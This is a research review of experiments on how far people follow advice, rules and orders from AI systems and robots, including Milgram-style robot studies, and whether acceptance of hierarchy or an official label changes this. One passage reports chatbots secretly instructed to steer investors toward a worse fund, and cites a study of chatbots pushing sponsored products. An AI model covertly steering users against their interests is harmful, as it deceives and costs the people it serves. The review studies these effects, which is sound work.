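In Ren and Hu's first experiment, 229 people chose between an AI doctor and a human doctor for a skin cancer screening, on a scale from 1 (the AI) to 8 (the human). People who imagined being a boss averaged 4.89, and those who imagined being an employee averaged 5.89. In another experiment, with 365 people, bosses were more willing than employees to accept an AI dating consultant (6.01 against 5.11 out of 9), but no more willing to accept an AI financial adviser (6.06 against 6.02). Ren and Hu argue that resistance to AI is largely emotional and that powerful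 people rely less on their feelings. They inferred this from the difference between the dating and finance results and did not measure how much people relied on their feelings.

They also tried a subtler method with 600 people. Mandarin has an ordinary and a respectful word for "you", and some participants read a hospital's text with the respectful one and other deferential phrases. These participants rated an AI doctor 6.59 out of 9, compared with 6.13 among those who read the ordinary version. The wording made no difference to ratings of a human doctor. It hardly changed how powerful people said they felt (3.68 against 3.46), so it may have worked another way, perhaps by making the AI doctor seem more polite.

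Respectful wording and an official label should have opposite effects on rank. A ministry's seal puts the software above the clerk who uses it, while the respectful "you" puts the patient above the AI doctor. Here, lowering the AI doctor's rank made people more willing to use it, but people who are willing to use a service may not obey it. Someone who feels superior to an AI doctor may be happy to see it because he expects to be free to ignore its advice.

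### When the machine ranks below the user

The hypothesis assumes that people rank the machine above themselves. The Chinese participants who preferred robots that hinted may not have done so. Someone who takes rank seriously but sees AI as a servant should follow its instructions less readily than an egalitarian would. Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) explore the related idea that being managed by an algorithm can signal a loss of status, both to the people it manages and to others.

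A simple model with invented numbers makes the argument more precise:

Weight of advice = 0.45 + 0.20 × h × r

Here h is a person's acceptance of hierarchy, from 0 to 1. The machine's rank, r, is −1 if the person places it below themselves, 0 if equal and 1 if above.

| | Machine below | Machine equal | Machine above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects hierarchy (h = 0) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fully accepts hierarchy (h = 1) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

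If half of the people who accept hierarchy rank the machine above themselves and half rank it below, they give its advice an average weight of 0.45, the same as people who reject hierarchy. A study would then find no correlation between accepting hierarchy and following the machine, even though hierarchy strongly affects everyone who accepts it. The weak correlations with trust in Chien and colleagues' survey could conceivably hide a split like this.

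In this model, an official label works by raising the machine's rank. Suppose a ministry's seal moves the benefits software from below the clerk to above her. The weight she gives its advice rises from 0.25 to 0.65 if she fully accepts hierarchy, and stays at 0.45 if she rejects hierarchy. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if people who accept hierarchy follow unlabelled AI less than others do.

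Researchers can use the model to explain almost any result. If hierarchical people follow AI more, researchers can say that those people ranked it above themselves, and if they follow it less, that they ranked it below. To avoid this, researchers have to establish the ranking before they see the results, either by asking participants about it or by giving the machine a definite role. *Public acceptance of AI robots*, based on a survey of 1,282 people in Taiwan, offers one possible measure, "technological power distance", the belief that AI is superior to humans in efficiency and effectiveness. But this is a belief about ability, and people do not usually think that a calculator outranks them because it is better at arithmetic.

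People who value rank probably also accept good advice from below. A company director can follow an accountant's tax advice without feeling that the accountant is in charge. A machine that people see as a servant should lose its legitimate power, but it can keep its expert power. If so, the argument applies mainly to machines that give instructions, and much less to those that supply information.

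Shanks, Mende and colleagues (2021) came fairly close to testing whether people who accept hierarchy resent a machine in charge. They ran four studies, two with live robots, of medical teams made up of humans and robots. Consumers were less favourably inclined towards teams led by a robot than towards teams led by a human, but this reluctance was weaker among people higher in power distance belief. The reluctance should have been stronger among these people if accepting hierarchy made them resent a machine that ranks above humans.

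One possible explanation is that putting the robot in charge gave it legitimate power, and people who accept hierarchy respected the appointment. This would support the hypothesis, but a patient is not the robot's subordinate. The human team member who takes orders from the robot loses status, and patients may not mind that much. A patient's willingness to use the team also doesn't show that the patient would do what the robot said. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott studied obedience itself in *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions*, and found that employees followed unethical instructions more readily from a human supervisor than from an AI.

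## Experiments on describing a system as expert or official

The simplest way to test a label's effect is to give everyone the same advice and change only the description of its source. Most experiments of this kind took place in a single country and did not account for how far participants accept hierarchy, so they test whether labels affect deference but not whether culture changes that effect. Some labels present the system as competent, which should raise its expert power. Others link it to an institution or give it a position, which should raise its legitimate power.

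### The same advice under different descriptions

Earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether people prefer advice from algorithms or from humans. In *Who is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) noticed that in experiments where people preferred the human's advice, researchers had usually described the human as a physician, a financial expert or something similar. The human was usually just another participant in the experiments where people preferred the algorithm. Hou and Jung set out to produce both results with a single procedure.

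Participants answered every question with a number from 0 to 100. Some questions were analytical, such as what percentage of a mixed colour was purple. Others concerned taste, such as how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another. After each answer, participants saw an adviser's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The suggestion was always their own first answer plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9, so someone who answered 40 might see 47. Because all suggestions were generated this way, no adviser could gain influence by giving better advice.

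In Hou and Jung's first experiment, the AI and the human had the same record, supposedly having scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. But the AI had a grand name, while the human was an anonymous worker from Mechanical Turk, the website where Hou and Jung recruited their participants. In the second experiment, they made the human sound more impressive and the algorithm less impressive.

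| | Description of the adviser | Weight of advice | Expert power | Legitimate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1:* AI | "Galaxy II Artificial Intelligence System", with a good record | 0.57 | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| *Experiment 1:* human | An anonymous worker with the same record | 0.45 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| *Experiment 2:* algorithm | A collection of several workers' answers | 0.45 | 13.2 | 10.4 |
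| *Experiment 2:* humans | A group of experts with years of experience | 0.58 | 16.6 | 11.8 |

People followed the AI more than the human in the first experiment and the humans more than the algorithm in the second, although all the advice came from the same formula. Whether people prefer algorithms to humans therefore depends heavily on which algorithm is compared with which humans.

Hou and Jung report average weights, which do not show whether a stronger description made more people adopt the suggestion outright, as they would an order. Adopting it also required only a small change, never more than nine points from what participants already thought. A clerk faces a much sharper disagreement when her software's instruction is to refuse a claim she would have paid.

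### Expert power as the explanation

After each set of questions, participants rated the adviser on four kinds of power based on French and Raven's scheme, including expert power and legitimate power, which comes from holding a position. Hou and Jung then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of a label's effect on behaviour occurred because the label changed a particular belief.

In the first experiment, participants rated the AI's expert power 3.0 points higher than the human's, and each extra point was associated with 0.037 more weight on the adviser's suggestions. Expert power therefore accounted for 3.0 × 0.037 = 0.11 of the 0.12 gap in weight between the AI and the human. Once the analysis took expert power into account, the remaining difference was only 0.016 and could easily have been due to chance. In the second experiment, expert power accounted for 3.38 × 0.030 = 0.10 of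 a gap of 0.13.

Ratings of legitimate power moved in the same direction, but only about half as far, and in the first experiment they did not fully account for the gap. This is unsurprising because none of the advisers held an official position. The experiments show that expert power can explain the effect of describing an adviser as competent, but they provide little evidence about the effect of an official endorsement such as a ministry's seal. Still, the descriptions that made an adviser seem more competent also made it seem somewhat more entitled to direct people. An expert label could turn advice into something like an order only if it had this side effect.

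The mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the experiments. Hou and Jung assigned the descriptions, but they did not control how expert each participant thought the adviser was. Participants also gave their ratings after using the advice. Someone who had just moved most of the way towards the AI's suggestions might have rated it as an expert to make sense of that choice.

The experts had significantly more influence than the algorithm on analytical questions but not on questions about taste, even though their experience was in art education and creativity. This fits poorly with the idea that participants were judging competence, and it suggests that the word "experts" may have worked partly as a general mark of status. However, the difference between the two kinds of question was only borderline significant (p = 0.058 in the more robust test).

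### Who remained in the sample

Hou and Jung excluded most of their participants, keeping 47 of 120 in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in a third experiment. In the first, 41 people failed an attention check, 23 gave answers so high or low that the suggestion would have fallen outside the scale, and 62 had at least one weight of advice below −0.5 or above 1.5. Some people fell into more than one of these groups.

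The last rule is strict when the advice is so close to the first answer. Suppose someone answers 40, sees 46 and settles on 50. Her weight of advice is 10 / 6 = 1.67, so the rule removes all twelve of her answers. Hou and Jung had a good reason for the rule, because many people in a pilot study had dragged the slider at random, and they registered the rules before collecting data. The rules do not remove people who copied the advice exactly. But the results describe a careful minority of American online workers, who may well read descriptions more closely than most software users.

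### Machines gain less from a description than people do

The most important comparison for the hypothesis is between stronger and weaker descriptions of the same kind of machine. Hou and Jung's first two experiments gave a difference in weight of 0.12, but each had different participants. Their third experiment compared the same two descriptions directly, with weights of 0.61 for the AI with the grand name and 0.51 for the algorithm made from workers' answers. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own, but combining them gives an effect of about 0.11, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.20.

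The same calculation for the human advisers, comparing the experts with the anonymous worker, gives about 0.20. In the third experiment, the experts had a weight of 0.69 and the worker 0.41, while a machine described only as "a computer", picked at random from an earlier experiment, had 0.56. So a description probably affects how far people follow a machine, but it may have a larger effect on how far they follow a human adviser.

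Ethical advice shows a similar contrast. In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) asked Americans to imagine situations such as a recruiter choosing between a friend and a stranger better suited to the job. An adviser told them that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable. Advice from an impartial human moved their answers by 16 points on a 100-point scale, and advice from an algorithm modelled on impartial humans moved them by 13, which was not significantly different. In another experiment, the human adviser was a convicted criminal and the algorithm imitated convicted criminals. Participants disregarded the criminal's advice, but the algorithm's advice still influenced them.

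If a bad description does so little to reduce a machine's influence, a good one may not be able to increase it much. Perhaps people assume that a computer is competent unless they see it fail, or don't know what a sentence about training data implies. Either way, researchers cannot assume that a title increases software's influence as it would a person's.

### Advice that comes with reasons

Hou and Jung's participants saw a number with no explanation and had only the description of its source to judge it by. In practice, AI systems often give reasons, and these may matter more than their source.

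Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, asked people about two difficult legal decisions, including whether to grant a prisoner parole. Participants gave an opinion, read an argument from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and gave their opinion again. In the first of two experiments, with 196 people, arguments for parole raised support by about 5 points out of 100, and arguments against it lowered support by about 9. The AI's arguments were about as persuasive as the human's, but people approved less of the AI giving advice. Its average approval ratings were 54 in the parole case and 49 in the other, compared with 62 and 59 for the human.

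The second experiment, with 211 people, compared the two advisers directly. Their arguments were again equally persuasive, but participants trusted the AI less, especially its morals. Aydin and Malle conclude that people judge an argument and its source separately, and they suspect that expert power may not be enough to explain how people respond to AI. In their first experiment, how much people approved of an adviser had no detectable relationship with how far they changed their minds, so a label can change what people say about a system without changing how far they follow it.

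*In Thy Recommendation We Trust* (Wang, Busljeta Banks and van Berlo, 2024) tested authority wording by showing 296 people a screenshot of a chatbot recommending three restaurants. The opening line attributed the recommendations either to experts or to other users. The experiment measured only trust, which is a limitation, and found no significant difference between the two versions. With a sample of this size, a difference of more than about a third of a standard deviation is unlikely.

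It is doubtful that participants understood the wording as intended. The researchers asked whether the recommendations seemed to rest on the opinions of experts (1) or on other users' choices (7). The average was 3.64 for people who saw the expert version and 2.67 for those who saw the other version. At face value, the expert wording made people less likely to think that experts were involved. The researchers concluded the opposite, so they may have reversed the scale or the averages by mistake. The experiment also had no version without an attribution, so both labels could have raised trust equally.

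### A chatbot that belongs to a bank

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested an institutional label with real money and a much larger sample. Investors decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same imaginary index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9 per cent of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and took 3 per cent. For an investment of x units per period,

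final value = (x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth

Growth is the same for both funds, so the better choice depends only on the amount invested, x. Before growth, an investment of 50 units becomes 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 units in A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 in B. An investment of 100 units becomes 89.2 in A and 91.2 in B. B is better above about 66.7 units, and A is better below that. The index's performance doesn't affect which fund is worse for a given investment, but most people can't tell which one it is at a glance.

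Each chatbot had secret instructions to promote a randomly chosen provider. Some investors saw it presented as a neutral AI adviser, and others as their bank's AI adviser. A third group chatted with another participant, who earned a commission if the investor chose the promoted provider. Each kind of adviser advised 600 investors. The table gives the percentage who chose the better fund. Without any advice, 63.7 per cent did.

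| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2 | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0 | 35.2 | 54.8 |
| Human on commission | 80.1 | 48.8 | 31.3 |

The last column shows the adviser's influence. The bank's name changed the chatbot's influence by only 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −7 to 11. Greubel and colleagues had expected the name to make investors more sceptical, because they also told investors that the bank could profit from their decision.

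That disclosure makes the result hard to interpret as a test of authority. The bank's name might have increased the chatbot's influence while the bank's financial interest reduced it, and the two effects could have cancelled out. A group that saw the bank's name without the disclosure would have shown whether this happened. A bank also has no right to tell its customers which fund to buy, so its name gives a chatbot little legitimate power. And like Aydin and Malle's advisers, the chatbot could give reasons, which may have reduced the label's effect.

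Greubel and colleagues also describe three recent experiments on the source of advice. Merkle (2025) found that people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. Yang and colleagues (2026) found that adding a human adviser to AI-generated advice can make customers more willing to follow it. Salvi and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots made people choose sponsored products more often, and that disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce this effect.

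All of these experiments concern commercial advice. In Merkle's experiment, the human held the credential but had no more influence than the chatbot. A regulator's approval or a ministry's seal on the AI itself might well have a different effect.

### Public and private AI in India

An experiment with 192 Indian students came closer to testing the effect of a government label. The students, 108 from a leading technology institute and 84 from a leading law school, read about six uses of AI, including cancer screening, catching people who travel on the metro without a ticket, and helping judges decide on bail. Half of the students read about systems from the public sector, and the other half about systems from private companies. All the students rated their support from 1 to 5.

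Students supported public AI more than private AI in five of the six cases, even after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as religion, caste and gender. This result counts somewhat against the distrust explanation, at least among elite students. If Indians had turned to AI mainly to escape the state, they should have preferred private AI or been indifferent.

The gap between public and private systems is weaker evidence of respect for official rank. In their written comments, students objected to private companies making money from public services, charging more for health care and misusing data. They could hold these views without thinking that the state deserves obedience. The exception was software that filters hate speech online, where one law student mentioned mistrust of a government that might silence people selectively. Every version also named a sector, so the gap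 could come entirely from dislike of private companies.

The students said whether they supported each system, but they never had to accept or reject one of its decisions. A student who prefers a public cancer test to a private one may still ask for a second opinion, and a commuter who opposes facial recognition on the metro may still pay the fine it produces. In the two legal cases, only the system's developer varied, so even the private version had an official user, the court. The researchers did not measure how far students accepted hierarchy, and no students from another country took part.

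### Robots in positions of authority

In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had a humanoid robot try to change people's answers in difficult memory and attention tasks. They distinguished formal authority, which comes from a role, from real authority, which they gave the robot by letting it control small payments and penalties. The robot was less persuasive as an authority than as a peer, and more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties.

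This is the opposite of what an official label should do. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not have accepted the robot as a legitimate authority, or may have found it domineering or felt that it threatened their autonomy. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* offers the explanation about legitimacy only for North America. If that explanation is right, the same experiment could give a different result in a country where people accept hierarchy more readily, which is roughly what the hypothesis predicts. People there would still have to accept that a robot can hold rank.

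The two roles differed in more than rank. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that the authoritative robot ran the experiment with Saunderson out of the room, while the peer robot assisted a human in charge. Participants could therefore see that a person with authority had accepted the peer robot as an assistant. French and Raven called this kind of acceptance designation, and the peer robot may have had more of it, despite being supposedly powerless. *Authoritative Robots* makes the related point that robots in experiments usually get their authority from a human, such as the experimenter who introduces them.

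The study also had only 32 participants, 16 in each role. With groups that small, a difference has to be about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant, so the true effect is probably smaller than the reported one.

Hou, Lee and Jung (2023) concluded in *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?* that robots in power can have more influence than humans on people's decisions. This seems to contradict Saunderson and Nejat's finding, but the two are compatible because Saunderson and Nejat compared a robot with the same robot in another role. A robot could lose influence by taking charge and still have more than a human does. But it is too simple to say that authority makes robots less persuasive.

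Other evidence suggests that a position gives a robot less power than it gives a person. In one of the studies by Shanks and colleagues, 97 students received live advice on nutrition from a doctor and an assistant, one a robot and the other a human. Students rated the human doctor's power over the assistant higher (5.54) than the robot doctor's (4.50), although both doctors had the same title and gave the assistant the same tasks. They were also much less willing to return to the robot doctor or recommend it.

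A ministry's seal may carry less weight in the same way when it appears on software. *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines legitimacy itself as an influence on compliance. *When Do Employees Follow AI Leaders?* (Juenke, Petri and colleagues, 2025) proposes studies of whether legitimacy explains when employees comply with an AI manager.

### Crossing a robot's position with power distance belief

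Of these experiments, only Shanks and colleagues' combined a position of authority with a measure of how much each person accepts hierarchy. They asked 201 people recruited on Mechanical Turk how much they agreed with ten statements, for instance that people in junior positions should not dispute their superiors' decisions. Each person then imagined going for a routine examination and watched a video of either a human doctor with a robot assistant or a robot doctor with a human assistant.

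This experiment is the source of the finding that people who accept hierarchy mind a robot leader less. Willingness to return to the doctor or recommend them averaged 4.01 for the robot and 5.09 for the human, and the gap was smaller among people with stronger power distance belief (p = 0.008 for the interaction). Above a score of 5.26 on the belief scale, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though at that score the robot doctor was still rated about 0.6 points lower.

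Careless answers could produce the same pattern. Someone who ticks 6 for every statement gets a high power distance score and reports being very willing to return to the doctor, whichever doctor they saw. If some participants answered this way, high scorers would be more willing to return on average, and their willingness would differ less between the doctors, as Shanks and colleagues found. This is a real risk because about a third of the participants in each of Hou and Jung's first two experiments, recruited on the same website, failed the attention check. Shanks and colleagues included all 201 people in their analysis.

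Even if the interaction is genuine, it differs from the one in the hypothesis, because the experiment compared a robot doctor with a human doctor, whereas the hypothesis concerns the same machine with and without a position. The experiment also measured willingness to use a service, not whether people followed instructions. The only figures on that come from a pilot study in which 13 women in a care home rated an exercise class on several statements, including whether they had followed the instructions. The ratings were lower when a robot led the class alongside the therapist than when the therapist had led it alone, but the study did not measure the women's power distance belief.

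In the published version, *Cobotic service teams and power dynamics*, Shanks, Scott and colleagues (2024) concede that the effect could sometimes reverse, because customers high in power distance belief might feel superior to technology and be less willing to accept a robot doctor.

Hou and Jung's task could test the hypothesis with few changes. Researchers would measure power distance belief some days beforehand, using statements worded in both directions so that people who agree with everything don't score high. All participants would then see the same suggestions from the same AI and learn its true accuracy, but only half would learn that a ministry had adopted it.

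## Experiments on obeying rules and orders from machines

Advice from a machine can only work like an order if people are willing to obey orders from machines. In most of these experiments, a machine sets a rule, gives an instruction or tells people to continue with something they want to stop. Few of the experiments compared cultures, so they mostly test this precondition of the hypothesis. Researchers have studied obedience to human authority for longer and in several countries, and their results give some idea of how much culture is likely to matter.

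### A costly rule with no purpose

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, gave 977 Americans a task in which obedience cost them money and benefited nobody. A participant sees 20 coins on a screen, and one disappears every second. She can press a button at any time and keep 10 cents for each coin left, so pressing it immediately earns $2. But the instructions include a rule to press the button only after a minus sign on the screen changes to a plus. The sign changes after 12 seconds, so following the rule costs her $1.20, and nobody punishes her for breaking it.

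Half of the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half learned that another user of the recruitment website Prolific had chosen it. They had to identify the rule-setter correctly before they could start. When the rule came from ChatGPT, 64.3 per cent followed it, compared with 63.9 per cent when it came from the human. Suri and colleagues had expected more people to follow the human's rule. The true difference could still be up to about 6 points in either direction.

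ChatGPT may have had no authority of its own in this experiment, even though participants followed its rule about as readily as a person's. The person was another online worker, with no right to tell anyone what to do. In a companion study, Suri and colleagues found that compliance also hardly depended on whether the rule came from the experimenter, an anonymous stranger, a supporter of the participant's own political party or a supporter of the opposing one. People who follow a political opponent's pointless rule as readily as the experimenter's are probably respecting the rule itself, or the researchers who put it on the screen.

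ChatGPT also had very little to do with the rule. The researchers wrote it and then asked ChatGPT 100 times whether it would impose it, and the answer was yes 45 times. (Of 291 people who answered the same question, 28 per cent said yes.)

These results count against the idea that an official source gives a rule much more force, at least in the United States. Naming the experimenter, the closest thing to an official source, made little difference. But neither study tested a ministry or an employer, which has more standing than a researcher on a website.

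### Other people's expectations and closeness to the rule-setter

If following the rule costs money and helps nobody, people must have another reason to follow it. Suri and colleagues considered two: respect for rules as such, and a wish to do what others do or approve of. They asked participants whether they would follow the rule if various shares of other people disapproved of breaking it, and some of the answers counted for payment. When at most a fifth of others disapproved of breaking the rule, 44 per cent would follow it, whether ChatGPT or a human had set it. When more than four fifths disapproved, 74 per cent would follow ChatGPT's rule and 80 per cent the human's. Roughly a third would follow the rule whatever others thought, and about one in six never would.

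By this report's calculation from the published averages, each 20-point rise in the share who disapproved added about 9 points to compliance. Suppose people in one country expect 80 per cent of their compatriots to disapprove of rule-breaking, and people in another expect 40 per cent. Compliance would then be about 18 points higher in the first country, even if nobody in either country had any special respect for AI. A researcher who compared the countries using only rules from ChatGPT could easily mistake this difference for deference to a machine.

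Participants also rated how close they felt to ChatGPT and to a fellow Prolific user by sliding two circles together, on a scale from 1 (far apart) to 11 (almost completely overlapping). The average rating was 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for the human. In the coin task, 67 per cent of participants with above-median closeness to ChatGPT followed its rule, compared with 62 per cent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Closeness mattered more in the questions about other people's disapproval. If about half of others disapproved of breaking ChatGPT's rule, 70 per cent of those who felt close to it would comply, compared with 51 per cent of those who felt distant. The pattern was similar for the human's rule.

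The link between closeness and compliance fits the hypothesis poorly, since someone who places a machine above herself should not feel that it overlaps with her. It looks more like referent power, which comes from identifying with somebody. But closeness may not cause compliance. Participants who felt close to ChatGPT also believed more strongly that people should follow rules in such situations (3.45 versus 2.89 out of 4), so they may have been more obliging in general.

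### Robots that press people to continue

Experiments with robots put stronger pressure on participants, and most borrow their design from Stanley Milgram. At Yale in 1961 and 1962, Milgram had an experimenter order people to give a protesting stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but about two thirds of participants in the standard versions continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

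Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, used a tedious task instead of the shocks. At the University of Manitoba in Canada, participants renamed computer files by hand, changing the ending from .jpg to .png, for up to 80 minutes. The researchers told them twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave at any time. If they tried to leave, the experimenter responded with up to four prompts, starting with "Please continue. We need more data" and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue."

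For half of the participants, the experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. For the others, it was a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice, controlled by a hidden person in the next room. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), by two of the researchers, reports that 86 per cent of those with the human experimenter obeyed for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent of those with the robot.

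Participants argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken but carried on anyway. These participants can hardly have been deferring to its expertise, so either they felt its position entitled it to give orders or they were obeying someone else.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, continued this work with a series of experiments and again found that about half of participants kept going for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. They compared the robot with a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. Neither the robot's body nor how autonomous it seemed had a detectable effect, and the researchers suggest that its perceived authority may matter more.

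*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) comes closer to the question of hierarchy. In the first of its two studies, 60 Americans searched radar images for military vehicles while a coach urged them to keep practising. The coach was a human, a Nao or a modified Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner), either in the room or on a video link. People complied with the robots for up to 11 minutes, but less than with the human. The coach's physical presence and human likeness had only weak effects, although with ten people in each of the six conditions, the study could reliably detect only large ones.

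The researchers then repeated the experiment, with an additional robot, among people from a culture with a strict chain of command. The results were much the same. Participants obeyed a robot less readily than a human, even though they were used to taking orders. They may be used to taking orders only from those with rank, which a robot coach does not have. This explanation would fit the hypothesis, but only a study that gave the robot a rank could confirm it.

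### Unethical instructions and humanlike machines

Unethical instructions are a harder test of authority than dull but harmless ones, such as renaming files, because employees have a better reason to refuse. In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 1,701 participants. Employees consistently followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI than from a human, partly because they saw less of a mind in the AI. The employee's age and general tendency to comply also played a part.

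Milgram thought that obedient people feel responsible to the authority but not for what it tells them to do, as Blass recounts in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (1999). This may help explain the role of mind, because people can hand over responsibility only to someone who can take it, and an AI that seems to have no mind may not be able to. If so, people should obey an AI more readily where they are willing to hold it responsible. Indian participants in Agrawal and colleagues' drone experiment held the AI expert much more responsible than OECD participants did, so the gap that Lanz and colleagues found might be smaller in India, although power distance would not necessarily be the reason.

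Sidney Scott-Sharoni's doctoral research at Georgia Tech seems to show the opposite, because people followed less humanlike agents more. In the first of her four experiments, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they thought the AI was, the less often they changed their answers. In the second, they made moral judgements, such as what to do after a restaurant had undercharged them. They liked the humanlike voice better but listened more to the robotic one. In the third, a game where each player could cooperate or not, participants became less cooperative over time with a humanlike partner but not with a robotic one. In the last, which simulated a self-driving car, participants did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

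Georgia Tech describes this as obedience, but the trivia and moral experiments were about advice, and players in a game are equals. Scott-Sharoni's explanation is that people think of machines as more objective than humans. This is a form of expert power, which should make people more willing to accept a machine's answers. Lanz and colleagues studied instructions, which require a supervisor with the standing to give them and perhaps the ability to take the blame. Seeming mechanical could therefore make people trust a machine's answers more but obey its orders less. None of these experiments tested this directly. If it is right, making software look more like a machine would strengthen its advice but would not give that advice the authority of an order.

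### Obeying the machine or the people behind it

A participant who obeys a robot in a laboratory may really be obeying the researchers who put it there. Cormier and colleagues warn of "a deflection of the authority role from the robot to a person" in a passage quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. Their cover story, that participants were helping the engineering department to test the robot, may have encouraged this. Someone could have kept renaming files as a favour to the engineers.

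The same doubt applies at work. A clerk in a benefits office may refuse a claim because the software recommends it, or because she assumes the ministry bought the software expecting staff to follow its recommendations. Employers can strengthen this impression by making recommendations harder to reject. Three experimental designs could separate the two explanations.

| Design | If people obey the machine itself | If people obey whoever installed it |
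|---|---|---|
| The installer says during the task that people are free to ignore the machine | They go on obeying | They obey less |
| The machine gives orders where nobody has introduced it | They still obey | They mostly ignore it |
| The same order, with the same official seal, also comes on paper | They obey the machine more than the paper | They obey both about equally |

Cormier and colleagues' experiment came close to the first design, since the researchers told participants that they could leave and the robot then urged them to stay. Nearly half stayed. But participants heard the permission before they started, and may have taken the robot's line "The experiment requires that you continue" as a newer message from the same researchers. The test would be cleaner if a researcher walked in halfway through and repeated that anyone could stop.

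If people obey the person behind a robot, making that person's role more obvious should increase obedience. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no such increase with their remote-controlled robot, but participants may have been thinking of the researchers in every condition.

In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues tried to give a robot authority that did not depend on a known person. They describe an earlier android copy of a famous professor that could get people to do questionable things such as shredding documents, but only if they already knew of the professor's achievements. Their own robot instead talked freely, reacted after irregular delays, moved at uneven speeds and detected what people were doing without looking at them. In an online experiment with 942 people who watched videos of the robot, this behaviour increased compliance with its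 requests, even though participants rated its authority lower. But the researchers had chosen the behaviour partly because it might make people suspect that a human was involved, so the robot's influence may still have depended on a perceived human.

If people obey a machine because of whoever installed it, that is consistent with the hypothesis that an official label gives a machine some of an institution's authority. But if a ministry's seal has the same effect on obedience whether it appears on a printed form or a screen, the machine itself adds nothing. Power distance may then explain how people treat ministries, and no separate theory about AI is needed.

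### Does culture change obedience to people?

If machines derive their authority from people, the effect of culture on obedience to people is a natural starting point. Thomas Blass compared Milgram-type experiments in the United States with those elsewhere. He reports in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Obedience Experiments at 50* (2011) that on average 61 per cent of participants obeyed fully in the American studies and 66 per cent in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

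The United States is not a very good country to compare with the rest of the world here, because several other countries score lower on power distance. The table therefore lists each country's obedience rate beside its Power Distance Index. Most of the rates come from Blass, but the Indian rate comes from a Maricopa Community Colleges textbook page that cites him. The Jordanian rate is the average of two studies, and Jordan's index is the score shared by the Arab countries.

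| Country | Power Distance Index | Fully obedient (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 11 | 80 |
| West Germany | 35 | 85 |
| Australia | 38 | 28 |
| United States | 40 | 61 |
| South Africa | 49 | 87.5 |
| Italy | 50 | 85 |
| Spain | 57 | 50 |
| India | 77 | 42 |
| Jordan | 80 | 68 |

The rank correlation between the two columns, calculated for this report, is about −0.2. With nine countries, it would have to reach roughly 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant, so there is no sign that people in more hierarchical countries obeyed more. Austria has the lowest power distance score in the table but nearly twice India's rate of obedience.

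These studies are a poor basis for ranking countries, though. The South African one was a student project with 16 participants. In Austria, the participants believed they were giving ultrasound that could damage skin, and one of the Jordanian studies tested children aged 6 to 16. Even within the United States, obedience ranged from 30 to 91 per cent, so differences in procedure could hide a moderate effect of culture, although a very large one would be harder to hide.

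It is also unclear which kind of power Milgram's experimenter had. Milgram thought that participants obeyed the experimenter because he was in charge, while critics thought they obeyed because they trusted a scientist who assured them that the shocks were not dangerous. Blass showed 35 students part of Milgram's film and had them rank six explanations for a participant's obedience. Expertise and legitimacy came first and second, with nearly equal average ranks (2.31 and 2.40). If people obeyed largely because they trusted an expert, the results are weaker evidence about legitimate power, where acceptance of hierarchy should matter most.

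However, expertise does not seem to be essential. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* describes a French version staged as a television game show, in which 81 per cent obeyed the host, who had a position of authority but no special knowledge of electric shocks.

### What this implies for machines

Milgram's experimenter stood in the room and gave direct orders. If power distance barely affects how people respond to him, as the small difference between countries suggests, it probably would not greatly affect how they respond to a seal on a screen.

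By a rough calculation, a study would need more than 5,000 people in each country to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of culture on obedience to machines. This assumes that culture changes obedience to people by 5 percentage points, the gap between Blass's averages. In Cormier and colleagues' experiment, participants obeyed the robot just over half as much as they obeyed the human. If the effect of culture shrinks in the same proportion, it would change obedience to machines by about 2.7 points.

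The best reply to this argument is that Milgram's procedure put people under so much pressure that their values had little effect on whether they obeyed. Someone reading a recommendation alone at a desk is freer to act on her own attitude to authority, so culture could matter more there.

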